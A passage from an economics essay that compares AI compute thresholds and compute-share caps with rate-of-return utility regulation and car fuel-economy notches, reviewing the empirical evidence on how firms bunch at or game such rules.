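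It also makes bunching harder to see. With F at 1, the final counts of the developers who respond are scattered between 90 and about 108, with no spike at 100 and no clear gap above it. *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions*, by Anagol, Davids and colleagues, models similar scatter among taxpayers, allowing for inattention, the difficulty of searching for alternatives and adjustments that people can make only in large steps. A company that trains one or two large models a year has few chances to adjust, so the same problem could arise with AI.

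The developer's expectations matter as much as the size of F. Suppose that most of the 25 is the one-time cost of building a testing team, and that the developer expects next year's model to cross the threshold anyway. Staying below it this year then only postpones the expense. At an interest rate of 10 percent, the delay is worth 2.3, and the window shrinks from 150 to 115. Fast growth in compute therefore weakens the incentive to hold back.

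A threshold that developers expect to rise has the opposite effect. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 would exceed 10^26, and warned that numbers like these could strain regulators. A developer that expects legislators to respond by raising the threshold above its next model would need a testing team for only one year. It saves the full 25 by training a smaller model or releasing the larger one later.

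The EU's power to designate models below its threshold weakens the incentive to bunch there. If a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the Commission will designate its model anyway, staying below the threshold saves it only 12.5 on average, and the top of the window falls from 150 to 135.

### Where the comparison with utilities holds

Both rules distort the mix of inputs by making one input worth more or less to the firm than its market price. The utility in the earlier example treated capital as if it cost 0.67 or 0.50 when it cost 1. A developer that wants q = 150 and holds its compute at 100 would save 2.25 on other inputs if it could use one more unit of compute, which costs 1. Neither firm buys anything useless, so an outsider would find the distortion hard to spot.

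A compute threshold differs from rate regulation in who responds, how much they can waste, and how long the effect lasts. The ceiling on returns affects every decision a utility makes about capital, and the waste grows as the allowed return approaches the cost of capital. A threshold does not affect most developers, and no developer wastes more than F. Its effect also fades as a company grows, while a utility faces the ceiling for as long as the regulator enforces it.

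AI developers also face competition, whereas the utility is a monopoly whose profit the ceiling limits directly. An AI developer's profit has no such limit, but a rival that crosses the threshold may attract its customers with a better AI model. The theoretical model above leaves out this effect by assuming that each developer reaches the capability it wants. If a developer that stayed at the threshold had to accept less capability, the revenue it lost to rivals would be a further reason to cross.

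### A cap on the share of compute used for research

A rule that limits a ratio is closer to utility regulation than a fixed compute threshold is. The EU's one-third test for companies that modify another company's model is a small example. A company that adds 4 × 10^24 FLOP to a model that took 10^25 to train becomes a provider, but not if the original model took 1.3 × 10^25. The company therefore has a reason to start from a larger model than it needs.

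The closest parallel is a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts and policy plans. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) want AI companies to publish audited accounts of their compute use and to limit the share used for research on making AI systems more capable. In their illustration, a company devotes 64 percent of its compute to such research and 19 percent to serving customers. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (very rapid progress driven by AI systems that improve AI) by a year. They say they are not very confident in any given detail.

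If R is the compute used for capabilities research and O is all other compute, the cap requires

R ≤ 0.15(R + O), so O ≥ 5.67R

A company at the cap that wants one more unit of research compute must therefore add about 5.7 units of other compute. It can raise its legal limit by buying more of other compute, as a utility can raise its allowed profit by enlarging its rate base. If an extra unit of research compute is worth three times its cost, the company would accept a loss of up to 35 cents on every dollar of other compute to obtain it. It might sell AI services below cost and so take customers from rivals that do no research, much as the Averch-Johnson utility enters a second market at a loss to enlarge its rate base.

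Idle chips would also increase the total if the rule counted them. Buying chips to leave them idle would be profitable only if research compute were worth more than 6.7 times its cost, and the company would do better to use the chips for customers at almost any price. Similarly, the firm in the Averch-Johnson model prefers useful capital to gold-plating.

Larsen and Dean want companies to move compute from capabilities research to customers and safety work, so some of the shift towards customers is the purpose of the cap and not a distortion. The distortion would be building data centres, or selling services at a loss, only to earn a larger research allowance. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator that divides a company's compute among the same three uses. It finds that compute for safety research should come from customers alone at some allocations,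 and from both customers and capabilities research at others. The company in the model starts with a committed stock of compute, so the paper does not test whether it would buy more chips to loosen a cap.

The same arithmetic applies to minimum shares. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest that a company might devote at least 70 percent of its compute to outside customers and 25 percent to safety work whose code and results it publishes. That leaves at most 5 percent for anything else, so a company at that limit would need 14 more units for customers and 5 more for published safety work for each unit it added to private research.

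Under an absolute limit, a company cannot raise its research allowance by enlarging its total compute, for example by buying chips for customers. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* recommends a hard cap on the total compute a company uses for research and development, with a progressive tax below the cap. The cap would give the company a strong reason to replace research compute with researchers, and the tax would give it a weaker one below the cap.

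How much the cap would achieve again depends on how easily labour can substitute for compute. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under this formula, if a company cut its research compute from 64 to 15 percent of an unchanged total, progress would fall to about half its earlier pace, and the company would need 3.3 times as much research labour to restore it. AI systems now supply some of that labour, but Larsen and Dean would count the compute those systems use toward the capped share.

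A limit only on training runs would let software research continue. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, expects this to create a "software overhang", a stock of unused improvements that could cause a burst of progress once large training runs resume.

### Measured and unmeasured work

A rule based on compute can also discourage work that the regulator wants. In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed a worker who divides effort among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Stronger rewards for the measured tasks draw effort away from the rest, so the employer may do better to offer weak rewards or none. A teacher paid by test scores, for example, may neglect skills the tests don't cover.

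An AI regulator that counts compute has a similar problem, because the count treats operations that make a model safer the same as those that make it more capable. Suppose a developer has used 98 units and plans to use another 4 to train the model to refuse dangerous requests. If crossing 100 costs 25, the cheapest response is to halve the safety training. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier call for accounting rules that reduce gaming without discouraging responsible efforts to limit risk. Regulators could exempt safety training from the count, but developers would then have a reason to describe other training as safety work.

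In the 1970s, when central banks were trying to control inflation through the money supply, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical relationships tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. This is now called Goodhart's law. Researchers measured the scaling laws, which link compute to capability, at a time when developers had no legal reason to avoid compute. In the threshold model with F = 25, reported compute is least informative about capability at the threshold, where the regulator relies on it most, because models that all report 100 units range in capability from 100 to 150.

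The weak point of a share cap is the definition of capabilities research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that still works when companies reframe projects to avoid the label, and they would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI progress. Dean and Larsen (2026), in the longer version of their proposal, warn that a company can misclassify research without anyone deliberately lying. They estimate that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried hard to evade the rule. If that means 6 percent of all compute, a company that reported using the 15 percent allowed by the cap could be using 21 percent, which is 40 percent more research compute than the cap allows.

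## What tests on real utilities found

Economists had debated the Averch-Johnson effect for more than a decade without a formal statistical test when Courville (1974) tested it in *Regulation and Efficiency in the Electric Utility Industry*. Electric utilities suited such a test because the Federal Power Commission published the output, fuel use and construction cost of individual power stations. Spending more on boilers and turbines can reduce the fuel needed to generate the same electricity, so a utility with a capital bias would spend more on them than the saved fuel was worth.

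### The first tests

Courville estimated how much extra electricity a plant gained from one more dollar of equipment and from one more dollar of fuel. The two gains are equal when a plant uses the cheapest mix of equipment and fuel. The extra dollar of equipment added less electricity than the extra dollar of fuel at nearly every plant.

In *Rate of Return Regulation and Efficiency in Production*, Spann (1974) estimated λ, the value to the firm of a slightly looser ceiling, which is zero if the ceiling has no effect. In *An Empirical Test of Regulatory Effects* (1975), H. Craig Petersen tested a different prediction, that both costs and capital's share of costs rise as the allowed return falls towards the cost of capital. Petersen compared plants under tighter and looser regulation, and counted regulation as tighter in states with a statewide utility commission.

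Three other studies found no such bias. William Boyes estimated λ much as Spann had, but for a different set of plants. John Fox asked whether utilities behaved like Averch-Johnson firms, unregulated profit-maximisers or companies that maximised revenue. *A Model of Regulation under Uncertainty and a Test of Regulatory Bias* (Baron and Taggart, 1977) describes a regulator that sets a price and a utility that chooses its plant knowing that the choice may influence that price.

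| Test | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Courville | 110 plants opened in 1948–55 and 1960–66 | Too much capital at 105 plants |
| Spann | 35 plants opened in 1959–63, and 24 companies in 1963 | λ of 0.50 to 0.57 for plants, 0.66 to 0.68 for companies |
| *An Empirical Test of Regulatory Effects* | Recently expanded plants, 1966–68 | In states with commissions, unit costs 7 percent higher and capital's share of costs 2.7 points higher |
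| Boyes | 60 plants opened in 1957–64 | λ of 0.02, not distinguishable from zero |
| Fox | 28 companies in 1967 | Only revenue maximisation fitted the data |
| Baron and Taggart | 48 companies in 1970 | Possibly too little capital |

Czamanski, Henderson and colleagues (1980), in *Regulation as a System of Incentives*, reviewed five of these tests for the US Department of Energy. They concluded that economists disagreed on whether utilities used too much capital, and that neither the theory nor the evidence was good enough to guide new regulation.

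### Why the results disagreed

McKay (1978), in *Two Essays on the Economics of Electricity Supply*, rebuilt the data behind the three tests that had found utilities using too much capital, and argued that all three rested on a mistaken view of how a power station works. A station's cost depends on its capacity (the most power it can supply at once) and its efficiency (how much electricity it gets from each unit of fuel). Regulators require a utility to meet demand at every moment, so it must build enough capacity for the peak, and only the money it spends on efficiency replaces fuel.

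Courville measured capital by total construction cost, which depends on both a plant's size and its cost per unit of capacity. Larger plants tend to be more efficient, so the calculation attributed to capital an effect of size. When McKay compared plants opened between 1960 and 1966, differences in cost per unit of capacity explained less than 1 percent of the differences in efficiency. McKay also had trouble reproducing the original figures. Courville had described using data from each plant's first full year of operation, but McKay got an indecisive result with those data. McKay came close to the published numbers only by picking the year in which each plant seemed to perform best.

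Petersen's comparison had a simpler flaw. Nine of the plants were in states without a statewide commission, and seven of those were in Texas, where every plant burned only natural gas. Only 4 of the 46 plants in the other states did. Gas plants are cheaper to build because they need no coal-handling equipment, so the unregulated plants would have had lower costs and a smaller share of capital even if regulation had no effect. Louisiana regulated its utilities but had plenty of gas, and its utilities overwhelmingly built gas plants too. This suggests that the fuel supply explained the difference.

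Spann's estimate shows at most that the ceiling affected the companies, not that they wasted capital, because property and corporate income taxes make capital more expensive and push a utility the other way, towards fuel. McKay calculated how large λ would have to be for regulation to cancel the effect of taxes. Even assuming no property tax and the highest allowed return in the sample, the data were consistent with an efficient mix of inputs. McKay also thought that Spann's λ was in effect the average ratio of the cost of capital to the allowed return, which can't be used to infer which inputs a company chose.

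The model predicts a bias only if the ceiling binds, and most of the early tests assumed that the average utility earned exactly what its regulator allowed. If it earned less, the ceiling did not bind, and using the earned return in place of the allowed one would bias the estimate. Most of the samples also come from years when formal rate reviews were rare, so regulators seldom enforced the ceiling. The choice of years also affected the results. Courville dropped the plants from 1956 to 1959 because they gave very different results, which Courville attributed to a price-fixing conspiracy among equipment manufacturers. Boyes kept some of those years, and McKay suspected that this was why Boyes and Spann disagreed.

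McKay then ran a narrower test on 39 plants, comparing the cost of making each plant more efficient with the value of the fuel this would save. The result depends on the cost of capital, which nobody observes directly and which earlier studies had assumed to be 6 to 8 percent. On McKay's best estimate, the plants had the cheapest mix of capital and fuel only if capital cost between 16.4 and 18.6 percent, so at 6 to 8 percent they had too little efficient equipment. The estimate was imprecise, but even at the end of its confidence range most favourable to a capital bias, the required cost of capital was between 7.2 and 8.0 percent, which is still not clear evidence of overinvestment.

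This test could not detect a capital bias in decisions about location, fuel or the number of plants. For example, a utility that builds a coal plant beside a mine enlarges its rate base with long transmission lines, but building there may also be the cheapest way to supply a distant city. To tell whether it is, a researcher would need to know every alternative the company has.

*A Frontier Approach to Testing the Averch-Johnson Hypothesis*, a later study, compared 337 plants with the most efficient among them. It reports that the plants used too much capital relative to fuel but not relative to labour. The excess was not significantly related to its supposed cause, the gap between the allowed return and the cost of capital.

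### Power plants that left regulation

In the late 1990s, some American states stopped setting prices for electricity generation, and their utilities sold power plants or transferred them to unregulated companies. The new owners had to sell electricity at market prices and bear their own costs. Other states abandoned similar plans after California's electricity crisis of 2000 and 2001, so more than half of the states hardly changed their rules. Economists could compare the same plant before and after it left regulation, then subtract the change over the same years at similar plants that stayed regulated. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of permanent differences between plants, such as the supply of gas in Texas.

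A 2007 study by Kira Fabrizio, Nancy Rose and Catherine Wolfram found that investor-owned plants in states that restructured cut their labour and other non-fuel expenses by 3 to 5 percent relative to investor-owned plants in states that did not. The savings came from greater effort, which the Averch-Johnson model leaves out, and not from a better mix of inputs.

Fowlie (2010), in *Emissions Trading, Electricity Restructuring, and Investment in Pollution Abatement*, studied a choice closer to the theory. An emissions trading programme required large plants to hold permits for the pollution that causes smog. Owners could install expensive equipment that removed most of it, or spend less on equipment and buy more permits. Plants in restructured markets were less likely than regulated or publicly owned plants to choose the most capital-intensive options, so more of the permitted pollution came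 from states with worse air quality. The regulated plants' preference for capital made them cleaner, which shows that a distortion that raises costs can still benefit people who live near the plant.

*When Does Regulation Distort Costs?* (Cicala 2014) compared 87 coal plants that left regulation with nearby plants that burned the same type of coal. The price the deregulated plants paid for coal fell by 12 percent, which saved about $1 billion a year. A comparison of all American coal plants, without matching neighbours, showed a fall of only about 5 percent, small enough to be due to chance. The comparison with neighbours is more convincing because coal is expensive to transport and its price changes differently from region to region. When Cicala let prices follow a separate path in each region, the national comparison showed a fall of about 13 percent.

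The price of natural gas did not change, even though the same utilities had owned both the coal and the gas plants. Gas is a uniform product with a public market price, so a regulator can easily see whether a utility has overpaid. Most coal is sold under confidential contracts, and each plant needs coal with particular characteristics, so a utility can justify an expensive purchase. Cicala concluded that utilities had overpaid where regulators could not check the price.

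Cicala also found signs of a capital bias. Coal plants had to reduce their sulphur emissions or buy permits. To reduce emissions, an owner could install a scrubber, which removes sulphur from the exhaust gases, or switch to low-sulphur coal from Wyoming. A scrubber cost about $400 per kilowatt of capacity, or $200 million for a 500-megawatt plant, which a regulated utility could add to its rate base. Only 3 of about 200 generating units installed one within six years of leaving regulation. By the end of the period, units that had left regulation were about half as likely to have a scrubber as similar regulated units.

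That fits Averch and Johnson's prediction, but another possible explanation is that regulators welcomed scrubbers for the mining jobs they preserved. A scrubber lets a plant keep burning high-sulphur coal from local mines, which some state legislatures tried to protect. In any case, about 90 percent of the fall in coal prices came from plants that had not switched fuels. In Cicala's results, the capital bias accounts for a small part of the fuel savings.

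Yozwiak (2025), in *Gold-Plate or Glint*, studied choices about power plant size, which McKay had been unable to judge. The study followed 800 coal, oil and gas plants from 1990 to 2010, of which 273 left regulation. Those 273 ended up 9.1 percent smaller on average than they would have been under regulation, a difference of 47 megawatts on an average of 522. Regulated plants grew while the others shrank. Differences in closure rates didn't explain the gap, and companies built new plants nearby at similar rates in both groups.

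Yozwiak estimates that the owners avoided about $25 billion of investment, with a confidence range of $9 billion to $41 billion. The plants that left regulation ran fewer hours a year, but while running they produced as much and used fuel as efficiently as the others. The lost revenue would exceed the avoided investment only under implausible assumptions about prices, so the smaller plants were probably more efficient overall. Plants that ran mainly when demand was high shrank by 12 to 14 percent, compared with 3.5 percent for plants that ran all day.

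This is strong evidence that regulated utilities built more than competing companies would have, but weaker evidence for the Averch-Johnson model in particular. McKay regarded excess capacity as closer to gold-plating, since it helps prevent outages but does not replace fuel. Utilities and regulators may also have wanted a larger margin against power cuts. However, Yozwiak finds that regulated plants expanded mainly in the conditions in which Joskow expected a capital bias to matter.

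Regulation also seems to have shifted what utilities invested in. Yozwiak cites a 2022 study by Cicala in which utilities that lost their power plants invested more in transmission and distribution lines, which stayed in the rate base. In other work Yozwiak cites, regulated utilities invested less in gas plants during the shale boom and favoured the coal plants they already owned.

### Allowed returns and investment

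The lines and pipes that remain under rate-of-return regulation provide a more direct test. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis (2025), in *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited*, collected about 3,600 rate cases of American electricity and gas utilities from 1980 to 2022. They compared the return that regulators allowed shareholders with estimates of the return shareholders would have required, based on interest rates and the riskiness of utility shares. On their central estimate, the allowed return exceeded the required return by 2 to 5 percentage points over the past three decades. With assumptions more favourable to utilities, the gap was 0.5 to 2 points.

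They then asked whether a utility invested more after its own gap widened. One extra percentage point was associated with 3 to 4 percent more capital and no significant change in operating expenses. The increase was clearest in local distribution networks. Comparing a utility with itself over time avoids many of the problems of the 1970s tests, but it doesn't show whether the higher return caused the investment. A regulator that wants more investment, for example to create jobs, may grant a higher return to get it. A utility can also acquire existing capital from another company, in which case nothing extra has been built.

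In the 1962 model, a higher allowed return reduces the excess of capital. Petersen tested that prediction and reported a larger share of capital where the allowed return was lower. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found more capital where it was higher, and they present this as possible new evidence for the Averch-Johnson effect. The two results cannot both confirm the 1962 model. The newer one fits Joskow and Schmalensee's view that in practice the regulator raises prices to cover each investment it approves, so a larger premium makes every project more attractive.

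Dunkle Werner and Jarvis estimate the cost to customers at about $7 billion a year, with a range of $3 billion to $11 billion. Most of it is the premium on equipment that utilities would have owned anyway. That money passes from customers to shareholders and is not a waste of resources. The cost of the extra investment is much smaller, and they call the Averch-Johnson distortion "largely a second order effect" for consumers.

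### Price caps

Regulators can also weaken the link between capital and profit by capping a company's prices instead of its rate of return. Under a price cap, the regulator sets a maximum price for several years, usually letting it rise each year by inflation minus an expected gain in productivity. Britain introduced this method for British Telecom in 1984, and many American states later adopted it for telephone companies. The company keeps what it saves until the next review, so it has a reason to choose the cheapest mix of inputs. Part of the incentive to add capital comes back if the regulator looks at the company's capital when it sets the next cap.

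In 2002 Chunrong Ai and David Sappington compared American telephone companies under price caps and other incentive schemes with companies under rate-of-return regulation. Those under incentive schemes modernised their networks more, but total investment, revenue and profit differed little. Price caps reduced costs mainly where the companies faced strong local competition. If rate-of-return regulation had biased telephone companies heavily towards capital, total investment should have fallen noticeably once that regulation ended.

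A company that keeps its savings can also save money by letting its service get worse. In a 2010 study of 78 American electricity distributors from 1993 to 1999, Anna Ter-Martirosyan and John Kwoka reported that customers of companies under incentive regulation had longer power cuts, though not more frequent ones. Service-quality standards could offset the difference. In studies of telephone service, some measures of quality improved and others got worse. As Holmström and Milgrom's analysis would predict, a price cap can draw effort away from repairs unless the regulator measures those too.

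### How large the bias was and how long it took to find

The estimates for plant size and network investment, 9.1 percent and 3 to 4 percent per point of extra return, are within the range the theory can produce, but they measure added capital rather than wasted spending. A plant 9 percent larger than necessary raises the cost of electricity by less than 9 percent, because fuel is a large part of the cost and the extra capacity has some value. The waste is therefore probably a few percent of utilities' costs, less than many textbook accounts of the theory suggest.

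Regulated utilities very probably chose more capital than they would have under competition. Fowlie, Cicala and Yozwiak studied different decisions with different methods, and each found that regulated companies tended to make more capital-heavy choices. The reason is much less certain, because concern for local mines, caution about power cuts and weak pressure to control costs would all lead to some of the same choices.

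Economists took 12 years to test the 1962 prediction formally and nearly 50 to compare regulated plants with deregulated ones. The comparison depended on detailed public accounts and on the California crisis, which happened to leave a large group of plants under the old rules. Britain had moved its telephone company to a price cap, and American states had begun to deregulate power plants, long before anyone could say with much confidence how large the capital bias was. AI developers publish no comparable accounts of what each model cost to build, and compute thresholds have existed only since 2023.

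## How firms responded to emissions and fuel-economy thresholds

Car regulation shows how firms respond to thresholds more clearly than utility regulation does, because governments publish the weight and fuel-economy rating of the models on sale. Researchers can often tell whether a company changed the car itself or only how it counts under the law.

### Ratings just over the line

Under the US Gas Guzzler Tax, which Congress passed in 1978, a manufacturer pays no tax on a car rated at 22.5 miles per gallon or more. It pays $1,000 on a car rated between 21.5 and 22.4, and the tax rises in steps to $7,700 for the least efficient cars. Each step is a notch, so raising a car's rating from 22.4 to 22.5 saves the manufacturer $1,000 per car.

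In *Car notches*, Sallee and Slemrod (2012) found that automakers adjusted their cars' ratings just enough to qualify for better tax treatment. Automakers did the same with the fuel-economy labels on new cars, where no tax was at stake. The labels showed whole numbers, so raising a car's rating from 29.4 to 29.5 miles per gallon changed its label from 29 to 30.

These small gains are probably real in most cases, since engineers can add a tenth of a mile per gallon late in the design by changing the tyres, gear ratios or engine settings. But they do little for the public. Going from 22.4 to 22.5 mpg saves about 31 gallons of fuel over 156,000 miles of driving, while the government loses the $1,000 tax. A manufacturer could sensibly spend up to $32 per gallon saved to avoid that tax, but once the car reaches 22.5 mpg, the tax gives no reason to improve it further.

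In an earlier review, *The Taxation of Fuel Economy*, Sallee (2010) concluded that such policies improve the fuel economy of new cars, but that a direct tax on fuel would achieve the same goals at lower cost. Replacing the steps with a smooth schedule would also remove the reward for hitting a particular number.

Carmakers seem to respond to notches much more precisely than the Pakistani taxpayers in Kleven and Waseem's study, many of whom ignored or misunderstood the tax schedule. Companies with engineers and lawyers rarely overlook a threshold that costs them money, and AI developers are like carmakers in this respect.

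### Heavier cars in Japan

Japan's fuel-economy standard is closer to the rule that Averch and Johnson analysed, because heavier cars have easier targets. Under the schedule for 2010, a 1,510 kg car had a target of 13 kilometres per litre, and a car 10 kg heavier had a target of 10.5. Each manufacturer had to meet the sales-weighted average of its cars' targets, so adding a little weight to one popular model eased the requirement for the whole company.

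Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, write the rule as

e ≥ σ(a) + κ

where e is fuel economy, a is weight, σ(a) is the part of the target that falls as weight rises, and κ sets the overall strictness. Let λ be the value of loosening the requirement slightly, as in the Averch-Johnson model. When the schedule is a smooth slope and companies can trade credits, carmakers add weight until

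value of the last kilogram to the buyer = its cost − λ × (steepness of the slope)

Carmakers therefore have an incentive to add weight, as rate-regulated utilities have an incentive to add capital. Tightening the standard raises λ and so increases the reward for weight, much as a lower ceiling on returns makes utilities waste more.

Japan's schedule has steps instead of a slope, so extra weight lowers a car's fuel-economy target only if it carries the car over the next step. Ito and Sallee used government data on all new vehicles sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013, about 1,200 to 1,700 versions a year. They found more than twice as many versions at the steps as at neighbouring weights, with the excess confined to a band 10 kg wide. They estimate that the rule led companies to make about 10 percent of vehicles heavier, by an average of 110 kg, or about a tenth of the car's weight.

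Manufacturers had to comply only in the target year, but the pile-ups are already clear in the data for 2001 to 2008. This may be because companies redesign cars only every few years and because buyers could see how a car compared with its target.

### How researchers estimate bunching

To estimate the rule's effect from the bunching of cars at a certain weight, a researcher has to know how many cars would have weighed that much without the rule. Ito and Sallee used a method that economists had developed for income tax data, and the step at 1,520 kg shows how it works.

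The study counted the car versions in each 10 kg weight group and fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the groups at the weight thresholds, where the rule would have inflated the numbers. The curve predicts how many versions each group would contain if no manufacturer had aimed for a threshold. At 1,520 kg it predicts about 104 versions, but the actual count is about 389, which is 285 more than predicted and 3.75 times as many.

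That calculation needs a correction because the extra cars at 1,520 kg would otherwise have appeared at other weights. The counts at those other weights are therefore too low, and so is a curve fitted to them. Ito and Sallee raised the curve until the total number of cars under it matched the real data. Raising it changes the excess, so they repeated the calculation until the results stopped changing.

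The estimated weight gain also depends on where the extra cars came from. Because the rule rewards adding weight, the estimate assumes they came from the range just below the step, between 1,270 and 1,520 kg, and disproportionately from the groups that fell furthest short of the curve. On that assumption, the average car at this step gained 115 kg. If the cars had come evenly from the whole range, the figure would be 125 kg. Some cars may have jumped two steps at once, in which case both figures are too low.

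The data cover every version on sale, so the margin of error, about 8 cars on the 285, reflects how well the curve fits rather than sampling error in the usual sense. Curves of different flexibility gave similar answers. Ito and Sallee counted versions, not sales, so the share of cars on the road that companies made heavier could be higher or lower than 10 percent.

### What can look like bunching

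The method assumes that the counts would follow a smooth curve without the rule, but they might not. Designers like round numbers, and several versions of a car may share a body and so weigh the same. A separate tax or safety rule may have a threshold in the same place. Companies may round the figures they report. A curve that is too stiff to follow the data will also show an excess where none exists.

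The best way to check whether the thresholds caused the pile-ups is to see whether the two move together. In 2009, Japan introduced a new schedule with narrower steps, which moved one threshold from 1,520 kg to 1,540 kg. The pile-up there also moved by 20 kg, and others moved with their thresholds. Neither a preference for round numbers nor the use of the same body for several models would explain these shifts.

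Kei cars, a Japanese class with engines below 0.66 litres, provide a second check. In 2009 the government also began paying $1,000 to buyers of any model that met the new standard, or $700 for kei cars. Ito and Sallee matched 675 versions sold in both 2008 and 2012. Most ordinary cars that newly qualified for the subsidy had become both more efficient and heavier. Most newly qualifying kei cars, for which extra weight barely lowers the fuel-economy target, had become more efficient and slightly lighter.

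A researcher looking for bunching among AI models would have far less data, since the step at 1,520 kg alone has several times as many observations as there are models near any compute threshold. The compute thresholds are also round numbers, 10^25 and 10^26, which developers may aim for when planning training runs, so a small cluster at 10^25 could appear without any law. A cluster that moved after legislators changed the threshold would be much better evidence that the law caused it.

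### What the extra weight cost

A heavier car is safer for its occupants but more dangerous to everyone else on the road. Using an American estimate of that danger, Ito and Sallee calculate that an extra 110 kg imposes about $2,000 of expected harm on other people over a car's life. If a tenth of the 5 million cars sold in Japan each year are affected, the total is about $1 billion a year, or roughly 100 additional deaths over the lifetime of each year's cars. They call this a back-of-the-envelope estimate. Heavier cars also burn more fuel, which works against the purpose of the standard.

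This response was real and clearly a distortion, but the rule may still have been better than a simpler one. Ito and Sallee used the redesigns after 2009 to estimate the cost of changing a car's weight and fuel use, then simulated three rules that would each cut average fuel use by about 10 percent.

| Rule | Cost per car | Part due to added weight |
|---|---|---|
| Target loosens with weight, every car must comply | $1,843 | $524 |
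| Same target for every car, no trading | $3,590 | None |
| Same target, companies can trade credits | $731 | None |

The uniform target does not distort firms' choice of weight, but it costs almost twice as much as the weight-based one because it requires very expensive improvements to large cars and none to small cars that already comply. Trading solves that problem without rewarding weight. Under different assumptions about redesign costs, all three figures roughly double and their order stays the same. High (2018) reports in *Size-based standards incentivize automakers to increase size of cars, study finds* that, in the published version of the study, the weight-based rule costs twice as much as a uniform one with trading.

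The simulation makes the weight-based rule look somewhat better than it is, because the simulation requires each car to comply. Japan's actual standard averages across a company's cars, which already evens out some of the cost.

American fuel-economy targets are now looser for vehicles with a larger footprint, the area of the rectangle between the four tyres. Koichiro Ito has argued that policy, as well as customers' taste, helps explain the growing production of pickups and SUVs. The Japanese evidence makes this plausible but is not a test of it. Footprint may be harder to change than weight, and changing it has different effects on safety. Ito and Sallee cite a model by Mark Jacobsen in which the American rule leaves road safety roughly unchanged.

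### The ethanol credit

American carmakers could also meet the fuel-economy standards without saving fuel. From the 1990s, they earned a large credit for each car that could run on both petrol and E85, a blend of up to 85 percent ethanol. The formula assumed that owners would use E85 for half their driving and counted each gallon of E85 as only 0.15 gallons of fuel. A car that travelled 25 miles on a gallon of petrol and 18 on a gallon of E85 therefore counted as getting 41 miles per gallon. Most owners rarely or never bought E85, which few filling stations sold.

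Carmakers fitted parts that tolerate ethanol, but their measured average fuel economy improved almost entirely because those cars were counted differently. This is like changing an AI training run so that some of it falls outside the legal count. Carmakers saved money, buyers got a feature that few of them used, and the public got smaller fuel savings than the standard was meant to deliver.

*Using Loopholes to Reveal the Marginal Cost of Regulation* (Anderson and Sallee, 2011) shows how the loophole can reveal the cost of complying through real fuel-economy improvements, which carmakers normally keep private. A carmaker can raise its average by converting more cars to E85 or by making real improvements, and it will use whichever is cheaper. Each further real improvement costs more than the last. If a carmaker converts some of its cars but stops short of the legal limit on the credit, its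 last real improvement must have cost about as much as the same gain from the loophole. Outsiders can estimate the cost of converting a car, so they can also estimate the cost of that improvement.

Suppose a company's cars average 25 miles per gallon and need to average 26. With the credit above, the company has to convert about 9.7 percent of them. At $100 to $200 per conversion, the extra mile per gallon costs $10 to $19 per car sold. Anderson and Sallee calculated $9 to $27 from real data. In an earlier version of the paper, they estimated $8 to $18 and noted that this was well below other recent estimates.

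The estimate depends on companies having used the loophole until it was no longer profitable. Jacobsen notes that they did not use it fully even though it was cheap. Anderson and Sallee infer from the unused credit that real improvements were cheap too. If companies held back for some other reason, such as a limit on how many models they could convert in a year, real improvements may have cost much more.

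The idea could be applied to compute thresholds. If a developer paid $2 million to restructure a training run to keep it below a threshold, outsiders would learn that avoiding the duties was worth at least $2 million to the developer. They could compare that figure with estimates of compliance costs, which companies have an interest in overstating.

### Laboratory tests and real roads in Europe

In 2009 the European Union adopted a limit on the average carbon dioxide emissions of each manufacturer's new cars, phased in from 2012. Officials used laboratory ratings to enforce it. Manufacturers had considerable latitude in the test, such as how they prepared the tyres and whether they started with a full battery. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, estimated that cars sold in 2001 used about 9 percent more fuel on the road than their ratings indicated,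 and those sold in 2015 about 42 percent more.

Reynaert and Sallee (2021), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, also documented a steep rise in this kind of gaming. In their simulations, buyers gained from it on balance under a wide range of assumptions, even when false ratings misled them.

An example with invented figures shows how that can happen. Suppose that meeting the standard honestly would add €1,000 to the cost of a car and save its owner €600 in fuel. A company that can meet it on paper for €100 saves €900, and competition forces it to pass the saving on in the price. The buyer gives up €600 of fuel savings but is still €300 better off. Buyers lose from the false rating itself only if it leads them to choose the wrong car. If one buyer in ten does so and loses €300 on average, the average loss across all buyers is €30. In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations, too,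 the harm from mistaken choices was about a tenth of the effect on prices under many of the assumptions they tried.

Buyers gain from gaming only if the standard is strict. If a real improvement in fuel economy cost €500 and saved €600 of fuel, a buyer would be better off with the improved car. The gain to buyers also leaves out the harm that the extra carbon dioxide does to people who never bought the car. Similarly, the public bears the risk when an AI developer uses favorable counting to stay under a threshold.

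Competition also encourages gaming. Reynaert and Sallee calculate that a standard roughly triples what a company gains by gaming when its rivals are honest. The better rating attracts customers, as it would without a standard, and the company also avoids the cost of compliance. A company that would prefer to report honestly may then find it hard to keep doing so.

In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that detected laboratory tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. American law bans such software, and Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017. A manufacturer that picks the most favourable conditions a test allows is following a badly written rule, which regulators can rewrite, as the EU did when it introduced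 a stricter test in 2017. But deception like Volkswagen's calls for inspections and penalties, whatever the rule is based on.

### Size limits for factories and farms

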